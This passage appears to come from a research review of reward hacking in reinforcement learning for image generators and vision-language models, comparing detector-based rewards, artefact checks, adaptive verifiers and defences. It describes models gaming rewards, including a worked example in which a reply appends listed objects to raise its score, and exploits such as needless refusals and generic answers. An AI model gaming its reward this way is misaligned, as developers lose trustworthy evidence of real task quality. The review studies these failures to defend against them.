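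Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, used Flow-GRPO's prompts to train a 3-billion-parameter generator. One part of the model generates an image as a sequence of 729 tokens and another turns them into the picture; GRPO changes only the first part. The trained model scored 0.91 on GenEval, compared with 0.87 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen-Image. Its clearest lead was on positions, where it scored 0.92 against 0.76. The comparison doesn't include the model's score before this training, so it doesn't show how much the reward added.

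In both cases, GenEval supplied the training reward as well as the test score. A higher score could therefore mean that the generator draws more accurately or only that it has learned to produce images that pass GenEval's detector. The lead over Qwen-Image is also smaller than the detector's error, since Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval scored Qwen-Image 11 points lower than people did.

Some of the gain may come from drawing objects in ways that detectors recognize more easily. In Bhatnagar's comparison of judges, the detector rejected correct images about half as often when they came from the generator trained on GenEval's reward. That comparison used a different detector from GenEval's, so the trained generator's images seem to be easier for detectors in general. This raises the score without correcting any mistakes, but it does little harm unless objects of the same kind, such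 as dining tables, all end up looking alike.

### Training with one detector and testing with another

Visual-CoG gives better evidence, because its developers trained with Grounding DINO and tested with the standard programs of GenEval, which uses Mask2Former, and T2I-CompBench. The generator was an open model called Show-o:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 68.3% | 83.9% |
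| GenEval, counting | 66.3% | 80.9% |
| GenEval, position | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| T2I-CompBench, spatial relations | 38.1% | 43.7% |
| Human evaluation on unusual scenes and puzzles | 55.2% | 78.6% |

The position score on GenEval rose by 48 points, while the spatial relations score on T2I-CompBench rose by less than 6. The scales differ, and T2I-CompBench's rule rejects many correct images, so it would show only part of a real gain. But GenEval is also closer to the training, since GenEval and the reward both use COCO's 80 classes and compare the centres of boxes to decide positions. A model that learned to exploit a flaw in that rule would raise both its reward and its GenEval score, whichever detector drew the boxes.

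The human evaluation is more reassuring. It covered 100 prompts, such as a purple dog next to a dinner table, with four images each. Human ratings improved by 23 points, compared with 19 for the automatic scores. The detector accounts for only part of this improvement, since Li and colleagues also rewarded two earlier stages, rewriting the prompt and refining the image. Without the direct reward for the finished image, the GenEval score still reached 78.1%, although the detector continued to influence the reward for rewriting.

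### What a detector reward does to images

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined the side effects of such rewards. They trained the image generator Janus-Pro on four rewards for about 3,000 steps: HPS, Grounding DINO, HPS and Grounding DINO together, and ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Throughout training they also recorded scores that the generator wasn't trained on:

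| Training reward | What rose | What fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Human-preference, aesthetic and image-quality scores | Simple scenes centred on the object |
| ORM | Its own score | The same scores | The same |
| HPS | HPS and the aesthetic score | Scores for how well the image matches the prompt | Garish, oversaturated colours |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both, moderately | Less, but the biases remained | Still oversaturated |

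These results are for the version with 1 billion parameters, but the version with 7 billion showed similar trends. Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards. With HPS as the only reward, the scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps.

All four rewards led to pictures with broken shapes, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. A detector that searches for a person and a bear may well find both in the picture of the bear-headed figure.

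Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards notice such artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one with an artefact:

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Equal scores | Artefact scored higher | Accuracy, with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
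| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Grounding DINO seldom scored the image with the artefact higher. In 71% of the pairs it gave both images the same score, since both contained the requested objects. In the fused-cups example, by contrast, the artefact scored higher than correct work. Artefacts here mostly don't lower the reward, so it doesn't discourage distorted shapes when training for some other quality happens to produce them.

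Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward (last row), asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as an additional reward. A program refined the question on about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model looked at the images the VLM had misjudged and rewrote the question, and the program kept the best versions.

Adding this reward improved the results on WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images:

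| Training reward | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.329 | 0.517 | 0.469 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.555 | 0.382 | 0.630 | 0.494 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| All three | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

These figures are more favourable to the detector reward than the paper's account of it. For the smaller model, training on Grounding DINO alone improved both realism and the overall score. For the larger one, it lowered realism and left the overall score unchanged, probably because a stronger generator has more quality to lose and fewer missing objects to fix. The reward clearly does produce artefacts, but whether it does more harm than good seems to depend on how good the generator was before training.

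GPT-4o is a VLM, like the model behind ArtifactReward, so the two may overlook the same artefacts. Some of the improvement could then come from replacing artefacts that VLMs detect with ones they miss. Human ratings of the trained models' images would show whether this happened.

### Rewards for answers in text

Models that describe images or answer questions about them can exploit a check by mentioning whatever it looks for. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models on questions about images, some of which a model should refuse to answer. One reward scored the decision to answer or refuse, and how many words of a reference answer the reply contained. A second reward added a check against a list of things visible in the image, with 19 entries on average. A VLM had made the lists in advance, but a list of detections would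 work the same way. The two new terms were:

evidence bonus = 1.5 × √(share of the list that the reply mentions)

invention penalty = 2 × share of the reply's content words found neither on the list nor in the reference answer

The total reward includes half of the bonus, minus 0.8 times the penalty and 0.01 for each word of the reply. Suppose the list has 16 single-word entries. A reply has eight content words, of which four are on the list and four are inventions. The model could then simply append the other 12 entries:

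| | Original reply | With 12 more objects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence bonus | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Invention penalty | −0.80 | −0.32 |
| Cost of the extra words | 0 | −0.12 |
| Total | −0.425 | +0.31 |

The reply is no more accurate than before and still contains all four invented details. Listing objects earns the bonus and also reduces the penalty, because the invented details become a smaller share of the words.

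Yao and colleagues had a larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B, label the replies that exploited the reward instead of doing the task, for example with needless refusals or generic answers. The evidence check raised their share at every model size:

| Model size | Without the evidence check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 11.9% | 14.1% |

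The test set has only 320 questions, so 2.2 points is about seven replies. The rows all change in the same direction, which is better evidence of an increase than any single row. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to replies that mention objects superficially, but the figures cover every kind of exploit, so they don't show how many replies merely listed objects.

In a second experiment, which used questions about charts, a VLM judged whether the image supported each reply. Its prompt warned about replies that only list objects, such as a refusal that adds "The image contains knives." With this check, the share of exploits fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps if the verifier is reliable and hurts if it isn't.

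This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the verifier. It used the word check on safety questions and the VLM on charts, so the task changed as well. The same VLM also checked the replies in training and labelled the exploits afterwards, so the lower rate may partly reflect replies that suit this particular judge. Training and testing on GenEval has the same problem.

### A verifier that chooses its checks

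In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) reward a model for the objects it mentions only if its answer is correct. Their verifier, Argos, selects suitable checks for each reply. It may compare a short answer with the reference word for word, allow a 5% error in a number, or have a language model compare meanings. ARM-Thinker also selects tools, but it learns to do so as a judge, while Argos selects them to train another model.

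The trained model marks each object it mentions with a point in the image. To check a point, Argos proceeds as follows:

1. An open-vocabulary detector searches for the object's name and returns a box.
2. A segmenter marks the object's pixels inside the box.
3. The point scores 1 if it lies on those pixels and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The spatial score is the average over all points.

(For charts and maps, where detectors work poorly, a model trained to point at objects replaces the detector.) If the answer is wrong, the reward is just the score for the answer. If it is correct, the reward is

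(answer + spatial score + 0.1 × reasoning score) / 2.1

The reasoning score is the probability that a larger model assigns to the answer after reading the reasoning. A correct answer with half of its points right and a reasoning score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.75. A wrong answer gets 0 even if every point is right, so listing objects can't compensate for a wrong answer.

The average still leaves room for exploits. A correct answer can point to one large, obvious object and get full marks for it. Argos also runs the spatial check only when a reply contains points. If the formula leaves out the spatial score when there are none, a correct answer without points earns more than a correct answer with a single wrong point, which gives the model an incentive to stop pointing.

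Tan and colleagues tested the parts of the reward in a smaller experiment with about 1,500 training examples. Compared with rewarding the answer alone, adding the spatial check raised results on four of eight benchmarks, left one unchanged and lowered three, with changes of about a point or less. The full reward, which also includes the reasoning score, was ahead on seven of the eight, by up to 2 points. The detector-based spatial check therefore has a small and uncertain benefit at this scale.

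They also found that when training rewarded only answers, the accuracy of the points dropped quickly and performance on new questions also fell. The drop on new questions is more informative, since rewarding a model for its points should keep them more accurate.

### Defences

**Testing with a different detector** can reveal reward hacking, though it doesn't prevent it. The Visual-CoG results show that this is practical, although the work wasn't designed to measure how much exploitation it catches. The second detector must have different weaknesses from the first. When Hong and colleagues trained the larger Janus-Pro with Grounding DINO as the reward, the ORM score rose too, but in their paired test both Grounding DINO and ORM had ignored most artefacts. A developer who used ORM to confirm the detector's result would therefore have missed the problem. Image-quality scores would have revealed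 it, because they measure something the reward leaves out.

**Combining different kinds of checks in the reward** is the best-tested defence, with mixed results. HPS and Grounding DINO together did better than either alone on WISE, but the artefacts remained until Hong and colleagues added a check aimed at them. If developers add the scores together, a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another, and training with both did favour HPS. Setting a condition, as Argos does by requiring a correct answer, prevents this, although Tan and colleagues didn't compare it with a plain sum.

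Two other approaches change where the reward comes from. Kim and Cho add noise to a generated image and reward the generator for recognising the noise it has to remove. When they applied this after training on PickScore, the scores for composition and legible writing improved, while PickScore fell slightly. But the generator can exploit this reward too, because noise is easy to recognise on an empty picture. Training on every generation step tended to produce blank images, so Kim and Cho had to limit training to the last 60% of the steps. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) proposes an adversarial reward, which keeps training the reward model as the generator changes. Its images won 70% of image-quality comparisons when the underlying reward was PickScore. Neither result shows how well the method would protect a reward based on counting boxes from exploitation.

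Human spot checks have found artefacts in finished models, but none of these studies tested whether regular checks during training would prevent them. If 5% of the accepted images exploit the detector in the same way, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. People should check a new sample of accepted images every few hundred steps.

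For text answers, Yao and colleagues' results suggest that it is more efficient to start by reading the replies whose reward has risen since before training. In several settings, exploits made up a larger share of these replies than of all replies.

**Stopping early** can work because exploits often take time to spread. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that it only halts training before the collapse, without removing the cause. Stopping early is also hard to time because the reward may not show when the pictures begin to get worse. In the example with the cups, it rises all the way to 1.00. Developers therefore need an outside measure, such as a quality score or the human samples, and should keep the version from before that measure starts to fall.

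A stronger KL penalty has a similar effect to stopping early, which is why Flow-GRPO uses one. The training algorithm also makes some difference. Yao and colleagues tested a deliberately bad reward that gave its highest score to one exact refusal phrase. GRPO led to exploits in 48% to 53% of replies, and RLOO, a similar algorithm, in 67% to 68%. Since the rate was high even with GRPO, these measures slow the damage from a bad check but don't make it safe to train on.
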